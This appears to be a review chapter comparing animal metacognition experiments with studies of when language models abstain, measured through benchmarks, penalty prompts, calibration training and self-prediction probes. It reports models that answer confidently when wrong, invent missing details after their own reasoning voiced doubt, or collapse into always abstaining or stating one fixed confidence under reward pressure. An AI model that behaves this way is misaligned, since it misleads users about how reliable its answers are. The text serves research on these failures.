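A subject should answer only if its chance of being right is above 1/2 when one reward is at stake, or above 4/5 when four are. A subject with a 70% chance should therefore answer with one reward at stake and cash out with four.

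Zakrzewski and colleagues found this kind of flexibility in both species. A model with one fixed strength per stimulus cannot produce it. But a reward learner could treat the size of the stake as part of the stimulus and learn that a medium-density box with four rewards at stake tends to lead to a loss. It would need experience with many combinations of density and stake, whereas a subject that already had an estimate of its chance of being right could change its threshold immediately. How quickly a subject adjusts would therefore be more informative than whether it adjusts.

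### What a good fit proves

By 2015 associative models had become influential. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church report that editors and reviewers had asked researchers to include them in their articles and had recommended rejection based on the results. The three researchers replied by fitting a second model, which they labelled "metacognitive", to Murph's data. This was the signal detection model with two cut-offs, which fitted best at density levels 27.1 and 34.2. Both models had two adjustable numbers, and the metacognitive model's average error was 0.014, compared with 0.019 for the associative model.

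They do not claim the better fit proves metacognition, because the two models turned out to be nearly interchangeable. When they fitted the metacognitive model to the associative model's predictions instead of the monkey's data, the average difference was only 0.0013. They also simulated 17 animals whose gaps between the cut-offs ranged from 0 to 32 levels, and fitted the associative model to each. As the gap widened, the fitted strength of declining rose along a smooth curve that explained 99.93% of the variation.

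In the associative model, the strength of answering dips in the middle of the range, while the strength of declining is constant. The two strengths are equal at two points, and the simulated animal declines between them. These points are the cut-offs of the signal detection model, and they move apart as the strength of declining increases.

Smith and colleagues conclude that treating an associative model's good fit as proof of associative learning affirms the consequent. The model will fit if an animal learned to decline through association, but it may also fit an animal that declined for another reason. By the same logic, a metacognitive model's good fit doesn't prove metacognition.

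That argument is sound, but the critics can make their main point without claiming that a fit proves association. Jozefowiez and colleagues wanted to show that a system with no metacognitive component can meet the usual behavioural criteria for metacognition. One working example is enough to show this, and the 2015 paper doesn't refute it. The equivalence also doesn't cover every associative model, because it holds between two descriptions of how an animal behaves after training. A model like Le Pelley's also describes how strengths change during learning, so unlike a model with two fixed cut-offs, it can make predictions about the effects of training order or a sudden change in rewards.

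Jozefowiez and colleagues argue that animal metacognition will be proven only when a model with metacognition explains the data better than models without it. The two-cut-off model does not count as a model with metacognition, because nothing in its mathematics is specific to self-monitoring.

In a 2013 study, Smith and colleagues gave macaques a second task to perform while they judged whether displays were sparse or dense. The extra load disrupted the animals' uncertainty responses, which they used to decline trials, far more than their "sparse" and "dense" responses. None of the associative models predicts this, because in all of them declining has a strength like any other response. The finding suggests that declining depends more on working memory or attention than the other two responses do. The information that the animal holds in working memory or attends to could still be either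 a sense of doubt or the recent history of penalties, and Smith and colleagues accept that the finding falls well short of showing conscious doubt.

### Morgan's canon as a tie-breaker

If both kinds of explanation fit, many psychologists would choose the associative one because of *Morgan's canon*, a rule that Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. It forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if one lower on the psychological scale can explain it. Jozefowiez and colleagues appeal to a related principle, Occam's razor, which they say "almost compels" the conclusion that animals lack metacognition.

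Heyes defends associative learning as a serious candidate for explaining almost any intelligent behaviour in animals, but she rejects Morgan's canon. Morgan justified the canon by assuming that a species could have a lower faculty without a higher one but never the reverse. The philosopher Elliott Sober showed that this assumption does not follow from Morgan's account of how faculties evolve. Evolutionary arguments also don't always favour the lower explanation. Complex mental processes may need large brains that use a lot of energy, which makes these processes unlikely in some species but more likely in a species that has a large brain or close relatives with the same ability. *The misbehaviour of a metacognitive monkey* (2015) uses this kind of reasoning to argue for controlled cognitive processing in macaques, citing primates' neurological adaptations and flexible social behaviour.

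Simplicity doesn't settle the question either. Heyes points out that an explanation can be simple in several ways, for example because it has few adjustable parameters, places little demand on memory or applies to many species. The two models of Murph's behaviour have the same number of adjustable parameters. Smith and colleagues appeal to the last kind of simplicity, arguing that because people and monkeys produce almost identical curves, it is simpler to suppose that both monitor their uncertainty than to invent a separate mechanism for monkeys. But Jozefowiez and colleagues suggest that if a model without metacognition explains the monkeys' behaviour, it may explain people's too. The similar curves are a reason to look for one mechanism in both species, but they don't show which mechanism it is.

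Without the canon, the associative explanation is still possible but is not the default. Heyes proposes instead stating both hypotheses in enough detail that they predict different results, and then testing them. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that low-level associative learning cannot fully account for the metacognitive-like behaviour of primates. That consensus rests on many experiments with different controls, since none of those described here rules out the associative explanation on its own. The predictions of the two explanations should differ most clearly when an animal's knowledge changes while the stimulus and its reward history stay the same. Some memory experiments come close to this by reusing the same few pictures, so that a picture's past rewards do not indicate whether the animal remembers seeing it on the current trial.

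## How training rewards shape when a language model abstains

Critics of the dolphin experiment asked whether declining had brought Natua rewards, and on which tones. We can ask the same about a language model. Its reward history comes mostly from *post-training*, the stages after initial training on text, when developers use examples, feedback and rewards to shape its answers. If post-training rewarded "I don't know" on certain kinds of question, the model may abstain on those questions without monitoring what it knows.

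### How post-training teaches abstention

Initial training does not teach a model to abstain when it should. Kalai and colleagues (2025) show that a model trained to imitate text will produce false statements even if the text contains no errors and includes examples of "I don't know". This is clearest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

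The simplest way to teach a model to abstain is to train it to imitate examples in which an assistant replies "I don't know." But whoever writes the examples may not know which questions this particular model can answer, so the model may learn to decline some that it could have answered.

Developers also train models on preference ratings, in which people compare answers, to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. This can discourage abstention, because raters tend to dislike answers that express uncertainty. Steyvers and Peters suggest that this is one reason models seldom express uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that such training rewards confident answers whether or not they are right.

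A more targeted method is to test the model on many questions, then train it to answer the ones it got right and abstain on the ones it got wrong. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, cites several 2024 projects that taught models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. This method ties the reward for abstaining to the model's own errors, much as time-outs tied Natua's rewards to the limits of his hearing. It also has the same weakness, because a model's errors may cluster on recognisable questions, such as those about obscure people, and the model could learn to decline all questions of that kind.

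### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured how different kinds of training affect abstention. They assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. Asking for clarification or pointing out the problem counted as abstention. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

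The researchers followed one model, Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of post-training. Demonstrations and preference training increased abstention on most kinds of question. The main exception was questions that left out necessary context, like the one about the dog. Abstention on these fell sharply during the demonstration stage, possibly because the examples included few of them. The last stage rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems, and this reduced abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that a clear-cut reward for correctness also affects how a model handles questions without a correct answer.

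Two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which developers had made them. They abstained less even in maths and science, where such models usually do best. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but did not help it abstain, and on one dataset it abstained less. The written reasoning often expressed doubt, but the model still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. A prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention in both kinds of model, so some of the failures came from a tendency to answer that instructions could change.

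These results cover models from 2024 and early 2025, and they measure how well a model reads questions more than they measure its self-knowledge. A model can notice that a question omits the dog's weight without checking its own knowledge. A model's score on AbstentionBench, whether low or high, is therefore weak evidence about whether it can detect gaps in what it knows.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

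A model rewarded only for correct answers should always guess, a point central to Kalai and colleagues' 2025 argument. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know". Under the declining rule, this scoring sets the threshold for answering at 0. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined scored answers this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

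Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models. Guessing can therefore spread even if no one rewards it directly during training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
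|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini in its default setting, although it makes almost four times as many errors. If each error cost k points, GPT-5-mini would come out ahead once

16.0 − 20.8k > 20.6 − 76.8k, or k > 0.08

A penalty of a tenth of a point would be enough to reverse the ranking.

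In the last row, when the prompt told GPT-5-mini to guess, it answered an additional 61.7% of all the questions but got only an additional 5.8% right. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. So it had mostly declined questions it would have failed, as Hampton's criteria require, though we can't tell from this how it identified them.

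GPT-5-mini's high abstention rate also limits the incentive argument, because it shows that developers can resist the pressure from accuracy scores to build models that guess. Not all developers resisted it in 2026. According to the blog Live in the Future, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5, released that April, answered 57% of the questions on its knowledge benchmark correctly, a record at the time. When the model didn't know an answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten.

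### Stating the penalty in the prompt

When experimenters change the payoffs, they can tell a language model in the prompt, whereas a monkey has to discover the change through experience. If training has taught a model to weigh its chance of being right against the payoffs, it should abstain more when the prompt states a larger penalty for wrong answers. A model with a fixed habit of answering would abstain no more often than before.

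Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that benchmarks should state the penalty for a wrong answer. In their 2026 article, they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the penalty rose. With a penalty of 1 point, stating the rule raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models still answered too often and scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

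Other models hardly reacted to penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on 1,273 medical questions under five penalty conditions, and no model ever abstained, though their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. With a 25-point penalty, even a model that is wrong 6% of the time loses an average of 0.56 points per question (0.94 − 0.06 × 25). On graduate-level science questions, several models abstained more as the penalty grew. But GPT-4o abstained on only 21% of them under a 100-point penalty, which makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence.

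The wording of a prompt can affect abstention far more than the confidence threshold it states. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on trivia questions, with a prompt that told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a given threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but with that line in place, abstention fell by less than 1 percentage point. The 91% rate was therefore mostly a response to the format instruction rather than a sign of caution.

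A model that fails to follow a stated threshold may still have information about its own accuracy but be unable to apply the rule. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, and their decisions still barely depended on the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models would have scored better under high penalties if they had applied the rule for abstaining to their own stated confidence. Instructing them to use that confidence made almost no difference.

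### Training with penalties and calibration rewards

If instructions are not enough, developers can build the penalty into training. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), the prompt specifies a confidence threshold τ. A right answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong answer loses τ, and abstaining earns 0. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − τ points on average, so it is better than abstaining only if p is above τ.

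A *calibration reward* applies the same idea to stated confidence. Suppose the model states a confidence q, and its answer counts only if q is above τ. Averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, the reward is

cq − q²/2

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward, pq − q²/2, is highest when q = p, so the model earns most by stating its true chance of being right. Fine-tuning with a related reward, for conveying uncertainty accurately to a listener, has improved the metacognitive sensitivity of stated confidence, as Steyvers and Peters report.

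But rewarding good estimates does not guarantee that a model has the information to make them. If a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it gets the most reward by stating its average accuracy every time. Moon saw a similar result after training a small model, OLMo 3 7B, on target confidence levels instead of rewards. In two of three training runs, the model stated 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers. Its calibration improved, but it had almost no metacognitive sensitivity, like the uniform subject that Cacioli imagined. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different confidence levels.

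Moon also trained OLMo to abstain, using 2,276 trivia questions and stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. The training examples had the model answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold. After training, it answered 31% of new questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1% and did no better than a model that always abstains. Training at four thresholds made the model answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" at the 75% threshold made both trained models answer about 93% of the questions.

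Rewards may work better when the penalty stays fixed. Moon cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a single model trained on varying penalties responded to them only weakly. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better at high penalties than an external program that applied a threshold. In other work that Moon cites, reinforcement learning led to models that always abstained.

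### Question types or an internal signal

A trained model that abstains may have learned which types of question to decline, such as those about minor politicians, or it may have learned to decline when a signal in its own processing, such as close competition between possible answers, indicates a likely error. If the model usually gets questions about minor politicians wrong, both strategies earn similar rewards in training, so we can't infer from a good score which one it learned.

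There is evidence that the consistency of a model's answers contains information about their accuracy that the model does not fully use when it ordinarily decides whether to abstain. Kalai and colleagues had each of the four models in their 2026 article answer every question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With a penalty of 1 point, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. The existence of such a signal does not show that abstention training taught a model to use it.

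Moon tested this more directly by training models to abstain using labels based on a different model's knowledge. If abstention training teaches a model to consult its own knowledge, its own labels should work better. They did not for OLMo, and Moon concluded that OLMo had learned a "difficulty prior", an estimate of how hard a question is in general. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with its own labels, which is some evidence for an internal signal, although the result comes from a single training run. The two models differed enough that we can't assume abstention training always has the same effect.

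A stronger test would change what a model knows after its abstention training has ended. Researchers could collect obscure questions that the model declines, then teach it the answers to a random half as plain statements of fact, with no more abstention training. If the model relies on an internal signal of what it knows, it should start answering that half and keep declining the rest. If it learned to avoid obscure questions, it should still decline them all. Studies of internal circuits, such as *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), could add evidence about the mechanism.

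Researchers studying an animal can also check an associative explanation against a record of every trial and reward in the experiment. Outsiders rarely have such a record for a language model. Tülu 3 and OLMo are exceptions because their developers published training data and copies of the models from intermediate stages. This let Kirichenko and colleagues link a drop in abstention to a probable gap in the training examples. Without similar access to GPT-5-mini, an associative explanation of its abstentions is hard to test or rule out. Outsiders cannot tell whether it declined 63% of SimpleQA because of demonstrations on similar trivia, penalties for errors or training on its own failures.

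## Public cues and private states

Rewards can teach an animal or a language model to decline tests, but they do not show what information the subject uses to choose which tests to decline. Hampton distinguishes *public cues*, which an outside observer could also use, from *private states*, which only the subject can access directly. For example, the delay before a memory test is a public cue, while the strength of the memory is a private state.

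He explains the difference with two questions. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you try to recall it and find out whether you can. Your colleague can't search your memory, so you should be the better judge. If a friend asks whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology, you can judge from how much psychology you have studied and roughly what six-year-olds ask, without recalling anything in particular. Your friend knows this too, so his judgement would be about as good as yours.

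Private access should therefore give a subject an advantage over an observer who has the same public information. Researchers can measure that advantage directly in language models by using a second model as the observer. With animals, they have mostly tried to exclude public cues one by one.

### Four mechanisms and their controls

An animal that relies on *environmental cues* declines tests in response to something a camera or microphone could record, such as the pitch of a tone or the similarity of two pictures. Experimenters control for this with a generalisation test, in which they change the stimuli or the conditions. If the animal immediately declines the right tests, the features that changed were not controlling its choices. Hampton suggests testing the dolphin Natua on a new range, with 3,100 Hz as the high tone and 2,200 to 3,099 Hz as the low ones. A dolphin that had only learned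 to avoid tones just below 2,100 Hz would have to relearn which ones to decline.

*Behavioural cues* come from the animal's own actions. A monkey that doesn't know which picture is correct often looks back and forth between the options and takes longer to choose. It can waver like this without registering its own ignorance, and can learn that wavering tends to precede an error. To rule out this cue, experimenters use a *prospective judgement*, in which the animal accepts or declines the test before seeing it and so has no options to waver between.

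*Response competition* can lead an animal to decline without having learned when to do so, if the possible answers and the decline button appear together. A monkey that remembers the right picture touches it at once. If no picture attracts the monkey strongly, it is more likely to touch the decline button because it hasn't already touched a picture. Experimenters can prevent this by offering the button only before or after the test.

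*Introspection*, in Hampton's sense, means that the animal declines in response to a private state, such as a weak memory. This need not involve consciousness. The animal might detect that it has a memory without access to the content, judge how vivid a remembered image is, or try to recall the occasion on which it saw the picture. Because no one can observe such a process from outside, Hampton thinks researchers can establish introspection only by ruling out other explanations. The conclusion depends on whether their list of explanations is complete, and he doubts that his own is.

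### The 2009 audit

Hampton applied this list to a selection of published experiments. He judged that introspection could explain every one. His verdicts on the other three mechanisms were:

| Experiment | Environmental cues | Behavioural cues | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, pitch (1995) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Macaques, pixel density (1997) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
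| Macaques, memory for lists (1998) | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Apes and macaques, looking into tubes for food (2001, 2004) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Rats, signal length (2007) | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Macaques, bets after answering (2007) | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Macaques, choice before a memory test (2001) | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

In six of the seven rows, at least one mechanism other than introspection remains possible. The list experiment, for example, has an elegant design that excludes one mechanism but leaves others. Monkeys saw four shapes one after another and then had to judge whether a test shape had been among them. They remembered the first and last shapes best, and they declined more often when the test shape came from the middle of the list. The experimenters had assigned 101 shapes to the four positions at random,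 so the monkeys could not tell a shape's position from its appearance. But the monkeys may have been slower to respond to the shapes they remembered poorly, and could have learned to decline whenever they were slow. One monkey, Baker, declined most often when the shape had not been on the list, although he usually got those trials right. Hampton suggests checking whether he was slow on them.

A rat judging the length of a signal and a monkey betting on its memory may succeed in different ways. The rows together therefore don't establish introspection, even though it is the only single mechanism that could explain all of them. An alternative excluded in one row could still explain another, so a convincing experiment has to exclude all three alternatives at once.

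Only Hampton's own 2001 experiment came close. Each monkey saw a picture and waited. It then chose whether to take a memory test that could earn it a favoured food or decline the test and receive a guaranteed but less appealing one. The test pictures appeared only after this choice, which excluded response competition and left little opportunity for behavioural cues. The pictures changed daily. The monkeys declined more often after longer delays, and they declined the great majority of tests when the experimenters had shown them no picture to remember.

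The trials without a picture are not decisive, because an outside observer could also see that no picture had appeared. They count against a learned habit only because such trials were new to the monkeys. Hampton also concedes that the monkeys might have learned to recognise when they were attentive, perhaps from their posture, and accepted tests only then. He therefore concludes only tentatively that introspection is the most likely explanation. Subias and colleagues reviewed the field 15 years later and still found no procedure that entirely ruled out non-metacognitive explanations.

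### Seven explanations of one behaviour

Earlier experiments had shown that macaques look for hidden food when they have not seen where it is, but reach for it immediately when they have. In 2015 Benjamin Basile, Hampton and colleagues tested seven explanations for this behaviour against one another in rhesus monkeys. They built a computer version of the task in which a monkey could either take a memory test straight away or see the answer again first.

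Six of the explanations did not involve memory monitoring. They included behavioural cues, response competition, a general habit of searching, and posture. Hampton recounts that animals in early delayed-response experiments could "remember" a location by keeping their bodies turned towards it. The researchers found no evidence for any of the six explanations. The monkeys asked to see the answer more often when their memory was poor, whether it had varied naturally or the experimenters had weakened it. There was also limited evidence that they monitored how easily a memory came to mind.

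This design avoids the main weakness of the 2009 literature by testing the rival explanations on a single behaviour. In *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*, Beran and Friedlein (2025) cite the study as one of those whose results cannot be explained by learned links between stimuli and responses alone. The monkeys may still have learned through reward to ask for the answer, with memory strength as the discriminative stimulus.

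### A metacognitive illusion

Ruling out every public cue may set a higher standard for animals than people meet. Allritz, McEwen and Call (2021), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, report that three chimpanzees' hands wavered more often between two pictures when the choice was harder. This wavering is both a public cue and a private one, because an observer can see it but only the chimpanzee can feel it. People use their own wavering too. In one experiment, people's feeling that they had almost made an error was related to their response time, more strongly so when the muscles of the wrong hand had twitched first. If a feeling that draws on such cues counts as metacognition in a person, it probably should in a chimpanzee too.

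Human confidence also depends on features of the stimulus. In a 2008 experiment by Matthew Rhodes and Alan Castel, people studied words in large or small print and predicted which ones they would recall. They expected to remember the large words better but did not. This error, which psychologists call a *metacognitive illusion*, suggests that people judge the strength of a memory partly by *fluency*, the ease with which they see or process something, and not only through direct access to the memory.

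Stephen Ferrigno, Nate Kornell and Jessica Cantlon looked for a similar illusion in monkeys in 2017. Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon (2019), in *A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans*, describe the experiment. The monkeys saw a line drawing and had to find it among four. They also placed a bet, either before the test or after answering but before learning whether they were right. A high bet won or lost three tokens, which the monkeys could later exchange for food, and a low bet earned one token whatever the answer. If p is the chance of being right, a high bet is better when

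3p − 3(1 − p) > 1, or p > 2/3

The experimenters then made half the drawings black and half light grey, on a white background. Contrast had no effect on accuracy, so it should not have affected the bets. But the monkeys bet high more often on the black drawings. The effect was small, but it remained when the experimenters controlled for accuracy.

Ferrigno and colleagues consider this strong evidence against a purely associative explanation. High bets on black drawings did not earn more than high bets on grey ones, and the monkeys lost tokens by using contrast as a guide. An animal that had simply learned which bets earned the most in this experiment would have ignored contrast.

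Their further claim, that an associative learner should maximise its rewards, is too strong, because learned habits sometimes carry over to situations where they bring no reward. If clear pictures had usually been easier to remember in a monkey's earlier experience, it could have learned to bet high on them and kept doing so in this task. The illusion therefore rules out the explanation that the monkey tracks only the current task's rewards, but not the explanation that it applies an old association where it no longer holds.

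The result also doesn't show that the monkeys had access to a private state. Contrast is a public cue, and the monkeys might have responded to the darkness of the drawing or to how easy it felt to see. The result does show a similar error in two species, which suggests that both use cues that are usually reliable. Ferrigno and colleagues found more such cues when they examined only the trials that the monkeys got right. The monkeys placed higher bets on complex or distinctive drawings, and lower bets when the wrong options looked like the right one. Unlike contrast, these features predicted accuracy, so reward could have taught the monkeys to use them.

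Beran and Friedlein found no effect of fluency on bets. In their last test, 15 capuchins and macaques had to remember either clip art or red triangular shapes. They were right 76% of the time with the clip art but only 28% with the shapes, where chance was 25%. Even so, 14 of the 15 made the same bet on about 90% or more of trials, whatever the stimulus. This is weak evidence about the illusion, because animals that nearly always bet the same way cannot show it. The payoffs may have contributed to the uniform betting. A correct answer earned four pellets after a high bet and two after a low one, so betting high earned twice as much food at any level of accuracy. The only advantage of a low bet was a shorter time-out after an error, 10 seconds instead of 30.

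### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

Researchers can make Hampton's comparison directly in language models by having one model predict its own behaviour and a second model predict the first one's behaviour from the same information. If the first model predicts better, that is evidence of *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with a person who knows she is hungry without observing her own behaviour. "Private" here means hidden from someone who sees only the model's inputs and outputs, since researchers who have an open model's files can read all of its internal activity.

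The standard version of the test comes from a 2024 study by Felix Binder and colleagues, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on data about the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. This advantage was often limited to simple tasks and did not reliably extend to unfamiliar ones.

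A model could succeed at this by simulating itself, working out its answer to the hypothetical prompt as it normally would and then reporting some property of that answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts this as privileged access, because the simulated answer is not available from the prompt, but holds that introspection also requires the model to monitor the process that produces its decisions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes the advantage to the model's own learned abstractions, and does not regard it as proof that the model is aware of how it processes information.

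A model that simulates itself might correctly predict that it will name Sydney as the capital of Australia without detecting that this answer is wrong. Tests in which a model predicts its own errors are therefore more relevant to uncertainty monitoring than tests in which it predicts its own answers.

Later studies have often found no privileged access. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two models of similar size, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. They trained one version of each model on data about its own behaviour and another on data about the other model's. Both models improved considerably, but a model trained to predict its own behaviour did no better than the other model trained on the same data.

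### Why the results disagree

Some of these tests cover things to which a model has no private access, such as *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. High temperatures make the text erratic. In a 2025 study, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan found that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence, which looked like introspection.

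*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested this by having four models judge whether sentences were written at a low temperature (0.5 or less) or a high one (1.5 or more). Sometimes a model reflected on a sentence it had just written, and sometimes it or another model judged the sentence from the prompt and text alone. Self-reflection gave no advantage, which is unsurprising because the software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its token probabilities. The model can detect the setting only through the text, which other models can also read.

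General habits are also largely public. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways on a set of evaluations. When the models saw a record of their own past behaviour, their predictions correlated with the actual rates at only 0.19. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted their behaviour from the same record and reached 0.28. But Claude Sonnet 4 may have been better at forecasting, so its lead doesn't show that the other models had no private information.

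Facts that a model must retrieve from memory are a better place to look. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. One probe, for instance, used Llama's activations as it processed a question to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. Another made the same prediction about Llama from a different model's activations on the same question.

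Across all the questions, the models' own probes had no consistent advantage. One reason is that the models tended to get the same questions right and wrong, with matching results on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. If Gemma's activations indicate that Gemma will get a question right, Llama probably will too. A signal private to Gemma can therefore also predict Llama's success and be mistaken for knowledge of Llama.

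Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions, each model's own probe now did better than the best outside probe, closing about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect one. In a version that included a fourth, larger model, the area under the curve on one set of trivia questions was 0.015 to 0.034 higher for a model's own probe. In maths, the outside probes did as well or better.

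The contrast fits Hampton's two examples. Whether a model can retrieve a particular fact depends on its own memory, like your recall of a book title. The difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem itself, so another model can judge it as well. On factual questions, the advantage was absent in the early layers of the network, appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through and then grew, as we would expect if it came from retrieving memories.

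The size of the advantage is hard to interpret because the selection of questions handicaps the outside probe. If Gemma's activations indicate that Gemma will succeed, they give the wrong prediction for Llama on every question where the two models' results differ. But this handicap exists only if Gemma's activations contain information specific to Gemma's own success. The gap is therefore evidence that models have some private information about their accuracy, even though this information added little to predictions over all the questions.

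### From private information to reports

A probe can find information that the model does not use. This may explain some of the negative results, because many tests depend on a model's statements about itself. In a 2025 study, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald compared models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, with the probabilities that the models assigned to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models, so they showed no special access to the probabilities available inside the model.

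*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (November 2026) found a similar gap in vision-language models. In 26 open models, the probability a model assigned to its own answers carried information about its particular strengths and weaknesses. The researchers trained one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, to state its accuracy on a kind of question after seeing five of its earlier answers, without being told which were right. Another model could infer as much from the same answers, so the result does not clearly show that the trained model was reporting private information.

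Other results are more favourable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a model trained to describe a network's activations usually does better if it starts as a copy of that network. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether models' explanations of their own behaviour helped other models predict it. These self-explanations helped more than explanations written by models from different families, even when those models were stronger. Some models may have benefited from access to their written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which did not produce any, also showed the advantage.

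Even an accurate report of something private may not come from monitoring. *Can LLMs Introspect?* discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices according to randomly generated preferences, then asked how much weight the models gave to each consideration. After further training on accurate self-reports, the models' reported weights correlated with the actual ones at about 0.75 in new areas. Models without this training could not guess the preferences, and the trained models could not infer them from their earlier choices because they made the choices and reports in separate conversations. But the first round of training may also have stored facts about the preferences, which the models could recall without observing how they made a decision. A model's report that it is bad at chemistry could likewise come from a stored fact, whereas uncertainty monitoring requires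 the model to detect that a particular answer is likely to be wrong.

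## Chosen tests compared with forced tests

A subject that monitors its uncertainty should decline the tests it would have failed. A declined test leaves no answer to score, so experimenters also give forced tests, which the subject cannot decline. If the subject has been declining the right tests, it should be more accurate on *chosen tests*, which it could have declined but took, than on forced ones. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, calls this gap "accuracy divergence". He recalls that researchers came to regard Hampton's 2001 macaque experiment, which measured this gap, as the gold standard for showing metacognition in animals.

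### Hampton's macaques

Hampton first trained the monkeys on an ordinary memory task. A clip-art picture appeared on a touchscreen, and after a delay the monkey had to find it among several pictures. He lengthened the delay until the monkeys remembered some pictures and forgot others.

He then let the monkey choose on some trials, always before the test pictures appeared, whether to take the test for a chance at a favourite food or decline it and get a less appealing one. On other trials the monkey had to take the test.

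The monkeys were more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones. In one monkey's results, which Crystal reproduces, this advantage was largest after long delays, when the monkey was most likely to have forgotten.

Hampton also ran trials without a picture, and the monkeys declined most of them. Because these trials gave the monkeys nothing to remember, the experimenter knows the memory is missing without having to infer it from errors.

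The trials without a picture also count against the idea that the monkeys accepted tests whenever they noticed they were alert. Hampton points out that this explanation needs an extra assumption, that seeing a picture makes a monkey alert. That seems possible, since a new picture might well rouse a bored monkey, but the assumption makes the explanation less simple.

### The arithmetic of declining

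Suppose a monkey remembers half of the pictures. It is right 95% of the time when it remembers and 25% of the time when it has forgotten and must guess among four pictures. On forced tests its accuracy is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.60

A perfect monitor would take only the tests it remembered and get 95% of them right. A monkey that declined at random would get 60% right, however often it declined. Most animals should fall somewhere in between. For example, a monkey might take 80% of the tests it remembers and 40% of those it has forgotten. Per 100 trials with a choice, the three monkeys would do as follows:

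| | Tests taken | Right answers | Accuracy on chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect monitor | 50 | 47.5 | 95% |
| Partial monitor | 60 | 43 | 72% |
| Declines 40% at random | 60 | 36 | 60% |

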